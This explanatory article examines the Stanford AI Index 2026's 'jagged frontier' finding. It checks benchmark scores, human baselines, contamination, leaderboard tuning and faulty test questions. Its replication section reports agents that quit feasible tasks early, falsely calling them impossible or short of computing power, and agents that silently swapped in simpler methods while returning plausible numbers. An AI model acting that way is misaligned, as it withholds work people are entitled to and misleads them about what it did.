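# The jagged frontier of AI capability in the Stanford AI Index 2026

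## What the AI Index reported and what "jagged" means

The AI Index is a yearly report on the state of artificial intelligence (AI) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). It gathers figures on research, technical performance, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion for readers ranging from legislators to journalists. The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026. One of its main findings was that an AI system had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best high school students, while the best model at reading analog clocks got them right only about half the time. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gave this as an example of AI's "jagged frontier". The term means that the boundary of what AI can do is uneven, so a system that succeeds at a task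 people find hard may fail at one they find easy.

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that began in December 2014. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes that project as a periodic assessment of the field and its effects on society. The Index supplies yearly numbers. Its tracking goes back to 2017, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford HAI's article on the release. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra et al., 2021) lists the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham as founding director and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute, as one of two co-directors at that time. Perrault co-chaired the 2026 edition with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California.

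Gil and Perrault's steering committee includes people from Anthropic and Google, two of the companies whose models the Index compares. Stanford HAI calls the Index independent and argues that neutral measurement matters more in a field where interested parties produce much of the data. For the jagged frontier, the committee's makeup matters less than the quality of the original tests, because the Index team mostly compiles results. It took its scores for science questions and computer tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, its clock scores from the clock benchmark's own leaderboard, and its household robot scores from a competition's leaderboard.

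### The finding in numbers

The fourth of the edition's fifteen top takeaways states that AI models can win an olympiad gold medal "but cannot reliably tell time". Stanford HAI's chapter *Technical Performance* (2026) repeats the point but uses a different phrase, "jagged intelligence", which it attributes to researchers. Neither passage defines its term. The first takeaway reports that several models now meet or exceed human scores on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, and the fifth reports that robots succeed in only 12% of household tasks.

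The table gives the results behind these statements, using the figures in the body of Stanford HAI's technical chapter.

| Task | Test | Best AI result | Human baseline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA Diamond | 93% | 81.2% (experts) | 2025 |
| Olympiad mathematics | International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 points, gold (Gemini Deep Think) | None given | 2025 |
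| Reading analog clocks | ClockBench | 50.6% (GPT-5.4 High) | 90.1% | March 2026 |
| Tasks on a computer | OSWorld | 66.3% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 72.35% (computer science students) | 2025 |
| Household tasks for robots | BEHAVIOR-1K | 12.4% (Robot Learning Collective) | None given | 2025 |

The AI Index gives slightly different figures for the clock test in different places, but the differences are too small to matter. The top takeaways give the AI score as 50.1%, while the chapter's text and chart, and the web version of its highlights, give 50.6%. The human score is 90.1% in the text and 90.7% in the chart.

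A larger problem is that the robots' 12.4% competition score comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a software simulation of the physical world, so no robot entered a house. The chapter's highlights refer to "real household tasks", and Lynch repeats the phrase, adding folding clothes and washing dishes as examples. The tasks are real in the sense that researchers chose them by asking people what they would like a robot to do at home.

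The headline contrast also involves two different systems. Google's Gemini Deep Think won the medal, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High read half the clocks correctly. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, treated them as one and attributed the clock failures to "the same top-tier model". Gemini Deep Think does not appear in the Index's clock chart, so the contrast does not show that any one model is good at olympiad problems and bad at clocks.

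Better evidence for that kind of unevenness sits elsewhere in the same chapter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, charts and tables. The best human expert scored 88.6%. On ClockBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%. Both tests require a model to interpret images, so the gap is not simply one between reading and seeing. (The MMMU figure is for the model's "thinking" mode, which may not match the clock setting exactly, but a gap of 75 points leaves plenty of room for that.)

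AI has weak spots besides clocks. Lynch lists learning from video, planning over many steps and financial analysis among the areas where it lags. Stanford HAI reports that frontier models beat human chemists on average on one chemistry test, but score below 20% when asked to replicate astrophysics research.

### What the terms mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a system gets right. This score makes comparison easy, but people can read too much into it. The essay *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review points out that accuracy alone reveals little about how well a system would handle small changes to the questions. It cites a study in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller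 than average. Several models then did much worse.

A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on a benchmark. The group is made up of experts for GPQA Diamond and computer science students for OSWorld. A model that exceeds the baseline has outscored those people under those conditions, which doesn't show how it would compare with anyone else.

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date, and newer models quickly replace them. In March 2026, the top models from four companies had scores around 1,500, within 25 points of one another, on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Many frontier models are also multimodal, meaning that they take in images as well as text. A model needs this ability to read a clock from a picture, but not to take GPQA, which is text only.

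An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions to complete a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that "can act in the world with limited human oversight", and adds that they remain prone to basic errors. On a computer, an agent looks at the screen, issues a click or a command, checks the result, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. One wrong click early on can make all the later steps fail, so an agent's score measures something different from a score on exam questions.

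### Where the word comes from

The observation is much older than the word "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Moravec's paradox, named after a 1988 work by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation, while low-level perception, which people manage without effort, took a lot.

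The term "jagged" comes from a September 2023 working paper in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland III and seven co-authors proposed that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that it does some tasks easily while others that seem about as difficult are beyond its abilities. They ran an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. The journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute.

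The abstract of the published version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier by how AI assistance affects people's work, improving performance on some tasks and worsening it on others, even within one workflow. The AI Index uses "jagged" to describe the scores of models working alone. A model's score on a task can differ from its effect on a person's work. A model that fails a task on its own may still save a person time on it, and a model that gets most answers right may do harm if the person cannot spot the wrong ones.

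The term "jagged intelligence" came ten months after the working paper. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had also led Tesla's self-driving work, published a short post titled *Jagged Intelligence* on 25 July 2024. He noted that the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems but got it wrong when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. They also made senseless moves in tic-tac-toe and miscounted the letter "r" in "barrier". Models that accepted images could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

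Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied within three minutes to point out the earlier phrase. Twenty minutes later Karpathy answered, "maybe I had come across it". In *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) reproduces the exchange and concludes that the study probably inspired Karpathy's term. In *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) credits Karpathy with the term, which seems fair for the exact words but gives him a little too much credit for the idea.

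Karpathy did not regard the failures as fundamental. In the post, he attributed them largely to a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", roughly a model's grasp of what it does and does not know, and predicted that better training would help. That prediction has held up reasonably well for the failures people were listing then. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses observers listed in 2024 and early 2025 have gone. Others have taken their place. A few months after the 2025 olympiad, several chatbots recommended walking when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told them that a car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive.

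### Three senses of "jagged"

People who call AI jagged may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In its plainest sense, "jagged" means that a system does well on some tasks and badly on others. By itself this is a weak claim, since it is also true of people. A system may score 93% on one test and 12% on another only because the second test is harder, and anyone can make a benchmark on which every system scores low.

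Karpathy judges AI against people in his post, writing that some things work extremely well "by human standards" and others fail catastrophically by the same standards. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the comparison explicit and call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". On their account, a model is jagged if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. A model with the same peaks and valleys as people counts as smooth, and so does one that is better than people at everything by the same margin.

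The Index's figures at least partly support this second claim. The best AI score is about 12 points above the expert score on GPQA Diamond but about 40 points below the human score on ClockBench. Test difficulty alone cannot explain that reversal. The household row is harder to use because the Index gives no human score for it, so the comparison relies on the surely safe assumption that most adults can do most chores.

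In the third sense, "jagged" means that users cannot tell in advance which tasks a model will get wrong. Karpathy wrote that "it's not always obvious which is which", though people can develop some intuition over time. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz, "There are gaps, and we don't always know where the gaps are." This may be partly because people judge AI as they would judge a colleague. According to The Yale Review essay, one kind of skill in humans can often predict similar skills. A person who can answer graduate physics questions can almost certainly read a clock, but the same can't be assumed of a model.

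A model's profile can be unusual but still predictable. Anyone who has read the AI Index knows not to trust a model with an analog clock, so that weakness need not surprise them, even though it is strange by human standards. A model could also match people closely on average and still fail on individual requests that no one would have flagged. Neither benchmark scores in general nor the five results in the table measure how well people can predict a model's failures. To measure that, researchers would have to ask users to predict where a model will fail and then check the predictions, or compare a model's tested profile with the one its users perceive, as Morris and colleagues suggest.

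Researchers have since used the word more broadly. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) applies it to findings such as larger models doing worse than smaller ones on certain tests, accuracy falling when a model reasons for longer, and performance collapsing once a problem passes some level of complexity. Most of these irregularities involve no comparison with people, and the contrast between the olympiad and the clock is not evidence for any of them.

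## How the report compares AI scores with human scores

The AI Index team converts each AI score into a percentage of a human score to compare AI with people across many tests at once. The chart covers eleven benchmarks between 2012 and 2025, from image classification to newer tests such as GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and OSWorld (tasks on a computer). A line above 100% means that the best AI system of that year beat the human baseline. The percentage depends on which AI score is used, which people set the baseline and how close both scores are to the top of the scale.

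### The calculation

The team gathers scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company disclosures such as papers, blog posts and product releases. It takes the companies' figures on trust, as the technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) openly states. For each benchmark and year, the team then picks the best-performing model and puts its score into this formula:

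100 × best AI score ÷ human baseline

On GPQA Diamond, the best score of 2025 was 93% and the experts' score was 81.2%. Dividing 93 by 81.2 puts the model at about 115% of the human baseline, or 15% better than the experts, although the scores differ by 12 percentage points. The chart leaves out ClockBench, the test of reading analog clocks, but the same calculation works for it.

| Benchmark | Best AI score | Human baseline | AI score as a share of the baseline | AI errors per human error |
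|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93% | 81.2% | 115% | 0.4 |
| OSWorld | 66.3% | 72.35% | 92% | 1.2 |
| ClockBench | 50.6% | 90.7% | 56% | 5.3 |

The right-hand column, which is not in the Index, uses the same scores but counts wrong answers instead of right ones. On ClockBench, the best model got 49.4% of the questions wrong and people got 9.3% wrong, so the model made about 5.3 times as many mistakes. Both descriptions are correct, but "56% of the human baseline" makes the model sound about half as good as a person at reading clocks, while "five times as many mistakes" makes it sound too unreliable to use.

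Comparing scores and comparing error counts give the most different results when people are nearly perfect. On an imaginary test where people score 99% and a model scores 95%, the model reaches 96% of the human baseline but makes five times as many mistakes as people do. The error count is probably more useful for deciding whether to trust a model with a task.

The better people did on a test, the lower the maximum percentage a model can reach on the Index's measure. A perfect score is 138% of the human baseline on OSWorld, 123% on GPQA Diamond and 110% on ClockBench. A model that read every clock correctly would therefore get a lower percentage than the current best model gets on GPQA Diamond's science questions.

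Guessing also slightly distorts the comparison. GPQA questions have four options, so random guesses are right about 25% of the time, while random guesses at the time on a clock are almost never right. Subtracting 25 points from both GPQA scores raises the AI score from 115% to 121% of the human score.

### What the baseline stands for

The people used to set the human baseline vary from test to test. They were students for OSWorld, a group of experts for GPQA Diamond, and the single best human expert for the college-level test MMMU. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 88.2% on MMMU, or 99.6% of the baseline. The chart plots MMMU and OSWorld on the same axis, even though a model just short of 100% of the baseline is close to the best expert found for MMMU but to a fairly ordinary computing student for OSWorld.

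The report always uses the highest score that any model achieved, while the human score on a test such as OSWorld covers a whole group, in that case computer science students. The comparison would be less favorable to AI if it used the best student's score or a typical model's score instead.

The Index gives no margin of error for these percentages. OSWorld has 369 tasks. If they are a random sample of the things people do on computers, a score of 66.3% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be from 61.5% to 71%. That is 85% to 98% of the human baseline. The human score is also uncertain, which would widen the range. So the data support the claim that the best agent was somewhat behind the students, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Stanford HAI notes that audits found many widely used benchmarks did not report statistical significance.

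### The best score on each test comes from a different system

The team picks the top scorer separately for each benchmark, so the results do not describe any one model. The olympiad medal and the best clock score came from two different models, and a third, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, led on OSWorld. The household record belongs to a team called Robot Learning Collective, whose entry was a policy, meaning a program that chooses a robot's movements. That policy cannot answer chemistry questions. Gemini Deep Think was not entered in the robot competition.

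Taken together, the scores show what the field could do if a user always picked the right system for the task. That is reasonable for a yearly report to track, but it is a poor guide to how any one product will perform.

Choosing the best model instead of a typical one makes a much larger difference on some tests than on others. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, the fifteen models that Stanford HAI charts all scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, and the median was less than four points below the top score. On ClockBench, the median of the fifteen charted models was 14.4%, which is 16% of the human baseline, compared with 56% for the best model. The "about half" in the Index's headline therefore applies to one model out of fifteen, and most of the others did far worse. On this evidence, the headline contrast understates how badly a typical frontier model read clocks in March 2026.

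The same model name can cover setups that score very differently. In the Index's chart of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract grid puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 43.3% at one setting and 72.9% in a version labelled "Refine". The benchmark allows both entries. Someone who looks only for the highest score will see 72.9%, but reproducing that result may cost more than a normal user would pay.

### The SWE-bench Verified figure

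SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in software. Each problem gives the model a real project's code and a description of a fault in it, both taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. According to the research group Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, and people checked them for validity.

Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but the highest score in the SWE-bench chart later in the same chapter is 76.8%, for Claude 4.5 Opus in February 2026. The 2025 figure and the chart would contradict each other if both gave the share of problems solved.

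"Close to 100%" most likely means close to 100% of the human baseline. The sentence appears in the discussion of the chart that uses that scale, and the same paragraph lists SWE-bench Verified among the tests where models are still below the baseline. In a later copy of the full report, Stanford HAI uses the phrase "near 100% of meeting the human baseline" in the first takeaway, which supports this reading, although the sentence in the technical chapter is unchanged.

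The "close to 100%" remains unexplained because neither the chapter nor its appendix, which repeats the rule about sources, gives a human score for SWE-bench Verified. If the best model's score of 76.8% is between 95% and 100% of the human baseline, then the baseline is between 77% and 81%, and the 2024 figure corresponds to between 46% and 49% of problems solved. Those numbers are believable, but it is hard to see where a baseline of about 80% would come from. Programmers had already fixed each of these faults in the original project, so the obvious human score is 100%, which would put the best model at 77% of the baseline.

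It is also unclear which AI score the team used, and the choice matters for this test. A model working on software needs a program, often called a scaffold, that lets it open files, run commands and see the results. Companies generally choose their own scaffolds, but the SWE-bench chart includes only results from one shared scaffold, so that differences in score reflect the models. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about model releases, welcomed the benchmark team's own runs with a simple shared agent because the scores "weren't self-reported by the labs". Stanford HAI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than 77% in its timeline of model releases and 71.4% in the chart. A different scaffold probably accounts for most of the gap of about six points, though the Index does not say so.

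Epoch AI runs 484 of this test's 500 problems and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It also significantly upgraded its own scaffold for the test in February 2026, so changes in scores over time may partly result from changes in the testing software.

The press mostly had no way of knowing this. The Decoder reported that performance on the benchmark "jumped from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a single year", although the best model on the Index's own chart left almost a quarter of the faults in the test unfixed. A reader of The Decoder would conclude that AI could now fix almost all of them.

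### Saturation and contamination

Stanford HAI is frank about the weaknesses of the tests it relies on. Its warnings about saturation and contamination apply most widely, and neither is unique to the Index. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that focus mainly on the limitations of current benchmarking.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to Stanford HAI, tests designed to stay hard for years can now saturate within months. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level cybersecurity tasks, the best score rose from 15% in 2024 to 93% in early 2026. Once models approach 100% on a benchmark, their score as a percentage of the human baseline stops rising, so a flat line at the top of the chart doesn't mean that the models have stopped improving.

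Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. The model can then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out, so its score overstates its ability on new problems. Stanford HAI cites the accusation, disputed by Meta, that the company may have trained its Llama 4 model on benchmark data. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes because the companies with the most capable models disclose little about their training data.

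Test makers can reduce the chance that models have already seen the questions in training. MathArena, a benchmark, tests models on mathematics contest problems soon after each contest, before the problems can enter training data. CaseLaw, a legal test, uses court decisions that are more recent than most models' training data and hard to obtain in bulk.

Another approach is to disguise a familiar problem. In a planning study whose results Stanford HAI charts, researchers gave models 360 tasks, such as stacking blocks in a required order, then scrambled the wording while keeping the same logic. GPT-5 solved 205 of the original tasks and 152 of the scrambled ones. LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible moves, solved 204 both times. The drop suggests that familiar words helped GPT-5 somewhat, but it doesn't prove that the answers were in its training data, since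 the scrambled text is also harder to follow.

Contamination can make a score too high but not too low. Relying on companies' own figures carries a similar risk, since a company has little reason to understate its results. These problems therefore cast less doubt on the Index's evidence that models fail at reading clocks and household tasks than on its evidence that they excel at exams.

### Adapting to a leaderboard

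Companies can raise their scores on Arena, the leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers, by tuning their models to what voters like or by entering many versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million Arena contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

They found that Arena let a few companies test versions privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. This gives an advantage even if the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Suppose that chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. Of 27 equally good versions, the luckiest will land about 10 points above its true level on average. With the top models of the four leading companies less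 than 25 points apart, an advantage of that size could change their order. (The Index team's own practice of picking each year's best score carries a milder form of the same bias.)

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared less than a third. They trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

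The experiment shows that adapting a model to Arena improves its results there, but not how much of any company's ranking comes from doing so. Critics could also point out that many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The authors disclose this and say their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

The finding is relevant to the Index's claim that the leading companies have become almost indistinguishable, because models that companies tune to the same voters may resemble one another more on Arena than elsewhere. It doesn't affect the comparison with people, because Arena has no human baseline.

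### Faulty questions and the 42% error

The Index team misread a figure from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) when it reported that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. Stanford HAI presents the 42% as the top of a range of "error rates" that starts at 2%.

The study looked for suspicious questions by checking which models answered them correctly. If a test measures one underlying ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do well on each question. When weak models get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, the question, the answer key or the grading may be faulty. For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues ranked the questions by how far they departed from the expected pattern and gave the 50 most suspicious to a reviewer. For instance, two licensed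 medical professionals checked questions from the medical tests, and a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment checked those from GSM8K.

The study reports the result as "Precision@50", the share of those 50 questions that turned out to be faulty. This measures how well the method finds faulty questions. It doesn't directly measure how many faulty questions the whole test contains, because the method picked those 50 as likely to be faulty.

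The Index team also seems to have copied the wrong numbers. The original chart prints the count of faulty questions beside each bar, so 42 means 42 out of 50, or 84%. That matches the "up to 84%" precision in the study's abstract, which Stanford HAI repeats in the same paragraph as the 42%. The Index's version of the chart also includes 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible with 50 questions because every percentage must be even. The later copy of the report still has the mistake.

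The share of faulty questions in GSM8K depends on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues put it at about 5% in their introduction, citing earlier work. But their analysis uses labels from that same work, which mark 88 of 997 questions, or about 9%, as invalid. They do not explain the difference. Their reviewer found 16 more, bringing the total to just over 10%. These are mostly questions with ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. In one, four girls raise a total of $2,180, but the key gives $2,280 because its writer added the wrong number.

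Counting automatic grading problems raises the share of questions judged invalid. The grading software for one question accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". When the researchers checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K and counted such cases, they judged about 30 invalid, about 28 of them because of grading problems. This is a serious defect in the scoring, but a better grader would fix it without any change to the questions.

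Errors on this scale can still change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the test was revised and second from the top afterwards. Such errors matter most when a benchmark is near saturation, because the remaining differences between models may be smaller than the number of bad questions. The study covers nine benchmarks, but none of the five behind the jagged frontier headline, so it gives no error rate for GPQA Diamond, OSWorld or ClockBench.

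The method could also flag sound questions if ability is jagged, because it treats a question as suspect when strong models miss it and weak models answer it correctly. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their expected pattern can fail to hold when a test draws on several distinct skills, and they use the statistics only to decide which questions a person should review. Deleting the flagged questions without that review could remove real evidence of unevenness from the test.

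## Graduate-level science questions

The AI Index's claim that models outscore experts on PhD-level science rests on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions come from a larger set, GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues at New York University and Anthropic published in November 2023. According to labindex, a site that catalogs benchmarks, the researchers created GPQA to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Such research needs questions whose answers a clever non-expert cannot check, even with a search engine.

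UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a guide to running the test, reproduces one of the physics questions. It asks which energy difference would allow two short-lived quantum states to be told apart, with four options ranging from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has no perfectly sharp energy, calculate the spread in energy from the states' lifetimes, and pick the option that exceeds it.

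### How the questions were written and checked

People who held or were working toward PhDs wrote the 448 questions in the main set. A second expert in the same field answered each question and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried to answer it. The term "Google-proof" refers to this last step, in which the non-experts could search the web freely and, as Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* notes, had more than 30 minutes per question. They still got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

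Experts in the right field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognized afterwards. Rein and colleagues included a question in the Diamond subset only if both experts who checked it agreed with the official answer and at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly. An expert who had answered wrongly could still count as agreeing if they admitted a clear mistake or showed that they understood the writer's explanation. Without that allowance, the selection rule would guarantee experts a score of 100% on Diamond.

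### Where the 81.2% comes from

| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | Full set | 34% |
| Experts in the field | Full set | 65% |
| The same experts, discounting recognized mistakes | Full set | 74% |
| The experts who checked the questions | Diamond | 81.2% |
| Experts with no part in checking them | Diamond | 69.7% |

The Index's human baseline of 81.2% is almost certainly too high. It is the score of the experts who checked the questions, and questions were kept partly because those experts had answered them correctly. The experts scored 16 points higher on Diamond than on the full GPQA set, even though Diamond is supposed to be the hardest part.

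A rough calculation shows that selection alone could produce a jump of that size. Out of every 100 expert answers on the full set, 65 were right and about 9 more were mistakes that the expert later recognized. Suppose that all the questions are equally hard for experts, and that a question is kept only if its answer is one of those 74. The experts would then score 65 out of 74, or 88%, on the questions that were kept.

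Some of the increase may be legitimate, since the same filter removes questions with a wrong or ambiguous answer key. The cleanest way to separate the two effects is to give the Diamond questions to new experts. UK Government BEIS lists a human baseline of 69.7%, which it credits only to "the paper". The number matches one that OpenAI published in September 2024, after it recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions for comparison with its model o1. If those experts were about as good as the original ones, selection added roughly 11 points to the Index's baseline and better questions added about 5. (They may not have been. OpenAI's recruits could have had less time or less reason to try hard.)

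The correction strengthens the Index's conclusion. A score of 93% is 115% of the Index's human baseline of 81.2%, but 133% of a baseline of 69.7%. The correction also means that models overtook experts some months earlier, when o1 beat OpenAI's recruits.

### Scores since 2023

The best GPT-4 setup scored 39% when GPQA came out. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to exceed the experts' score of 81.2%, with 87.7% in late 2024, and the best score of 2025 was 93%. OpenAI reported the o3 figure itself, before releasing the model. Steel.dev gives 83.4% for o3 at its high setting, about two points above the experts' score and within the margin of error for a test of this length.

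Scores depend heavily on how long a model reasons before answering. In December 2025, UK Government BEIS recorded 92.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a 70-minute run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% in under five minutes, and GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in about two. The run times suggest that the two faster models did little reasoning, and at those settings neither clearly beat the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's experts. Formatting can also affect scores, because Epoch AI, whose runs the Index uses, gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. A weak model can therefore score below chance.

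GPQA Diamond is close to saturated. By June 2026 the top scores were 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 93.5% for GPT-5.5, according to labindex, which also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. That would be 16 of the 198 questions, and a model that scores 93% misses 14, so the remaining errors may reflect flaws in the questions as much as limits of the models.

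### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a newer and harder test of academic knowledge, covering dozens of subjects. Its questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, and some include an image. Stanford HAI says it has 2,700 questions, while Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 2,500. The best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year and passed 50% by spring 2026.

The first scores were low partly because the organizers tried candidate questions on the leading models of the time and rejected those that the models could answer. This filter lowered the models' scores, whereas GPQA's raised its experts' scores. A new model with the same overall ability but different gaps in its knowledge would score higher than its predecessors on questions chosen because those predecessors got them wrong. This probably accounts for some of the 30-point gain, although the effect should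 fade with each generation and cannot easily explain a score above 50%.

Stanford HAI gives no human score for this test, so the results don't show whether AI is ahead of or behind people. No single person could be an expert in all of the test's subjects anyway. Stanford HAI also notes that models still make many errors with high confidence.

### Chemistry

The Index's science chapter contrasts exam results like these with results on research tasks. One of its highlights is that frontier models "outperform human chemists on average but cannot reproduce published research". Both claims need some correction.

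The first half refers to ChemBench. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2,700 questions, most of them multiple choice, and compared leading models with a group of chemists. They found that, on average across the questions, the best models did better than the best chemists in the study. Stanford HAI reports this correctly in the body of its chapter, but in the highlight it makes the weaker claim that models surpass "human expert averages", apparently by applying "on average" to the chemists instead of the questions.

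Mirza and colleagues also found that models struggled with some basic tasks and were overconfident. The chemists hesitated and questioned their own conclusions more often, according to *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, an article from the University of Jena, where the project began. A score that counts only right answers doesn't measure this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to act on an answer.

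Models do less well when they have to construct an answer. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) tests them on 816 organic chemistry questions that need short answers instead of a choice between options. Three models that reason before answering, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 50% to 57% right at their highest settings. Models that don't reason first got 3% to 7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. The questions also differ from ChemBench's, so the format may not explain all of the difference in scores between the two tests. The models date from early 2025.

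### Replicating published research

The second half of the highlight is based on ReplicationBench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce the results of astrophysics papers. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan et al., 2025) splits 20 peer-reviewed papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the original paper. The easiest tasks, such as counting the stars in a catalog that meet four conditions, would take an expert a few minutes. The hardest, such as rebuilding a method for calculating gravitational forces in a simulation, would take several weeks.

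An agent receives the paper, the data, a place to run code and up to six hours to work. Ye and colleagues removed the key results from the papers so that agents could not copy them. An agent gets credit for a task only if every number in its answer falls within a tolerance set in advance. To check for memorization, they also had models guess the answers without running code, and none got more than 9% right.

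Stanford HAI reports that frontier models score below 20%, which matches the paper's abstract. The results table gives 22% for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19% when harder tasks count for more, which may be the source of the abstract's figure. Taking the best of several attempts at each paper raised the score to 39%. "Cannot reproduce published research" is therefore too strong, since the agents could reproduce quite a lot of it, though not reliably.

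Ye and colleagues worked with astrophysicists to find out why attempts failed. Many agents gave up early, claiming a task was impossible or needed more computing power. OpenAI's o4-mini stopped after a median of two minutes, though it was allowed six hours. Other agents left out steps an expert would know to include, or swapped the paper's method for a simpler one. A non-expert might not notice these errors, because the agent still delivers a plausible number.

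All seven models in that study came out in 2025. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 survey, warns that an older model's score reveals little about a newer one. Even so, the survey reports that no agent tested on PRBench, another 2026 benchmark, reproduced a physics paper from start to finish.

The best recent evidence comes from UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which tests ten combinations of model and software, with models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each of its 93 tasks is built around a key experiment from a different paper, in fields from antenna design to computational biology. Agents must use each field's specialist software. The evaluators delete the agent's output, rerun its code from scratch and grade only what the rerun produces.

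The best agent fully reproduced 13 of the 93 experiments (14%), meaning it scored above 90% on each of those tasks' criteria. For 71 of the experiments, no agent achieved a full reproduction. With partial credit, average scores ranged from 28% to 59%. The 14% here and the 22% on ReplicationBench show that complete replication was still rare for frontier agents in October 2026, but they are not evidence of a decline because they come from different papers and scoring rules. An expert had completed each task before it entered the benchmark, so the tasks were feasible.

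Difficulty also varies by field. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that agents generally had more trouble with papers that apply AI to science than with papers about machine learning itself, though each attempt was limited to one hour and one graphics processor.

Sometimes the paper is at fault because it doesn't specify every choice behind its result. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had agents work through 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and judged that 11 left open at least one choice that affected how to reach the published number. In a fourteenth paper, about old stars near the center of the Milky Way, they ran all twelve combinations of three such choices. The estimates of how far the stars spread ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one combination matched the published 2.7.

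In that case, the paper did contain the decisive detail, a small correction to the distance measurements. The agents read it but didn't realize that it applied to the later calculation. The ambiguity excuses some failures, but an experienced astronomer would probably have made this connection. The benchmarks above also reduce ambiguity because authors or other experts spell out each task.

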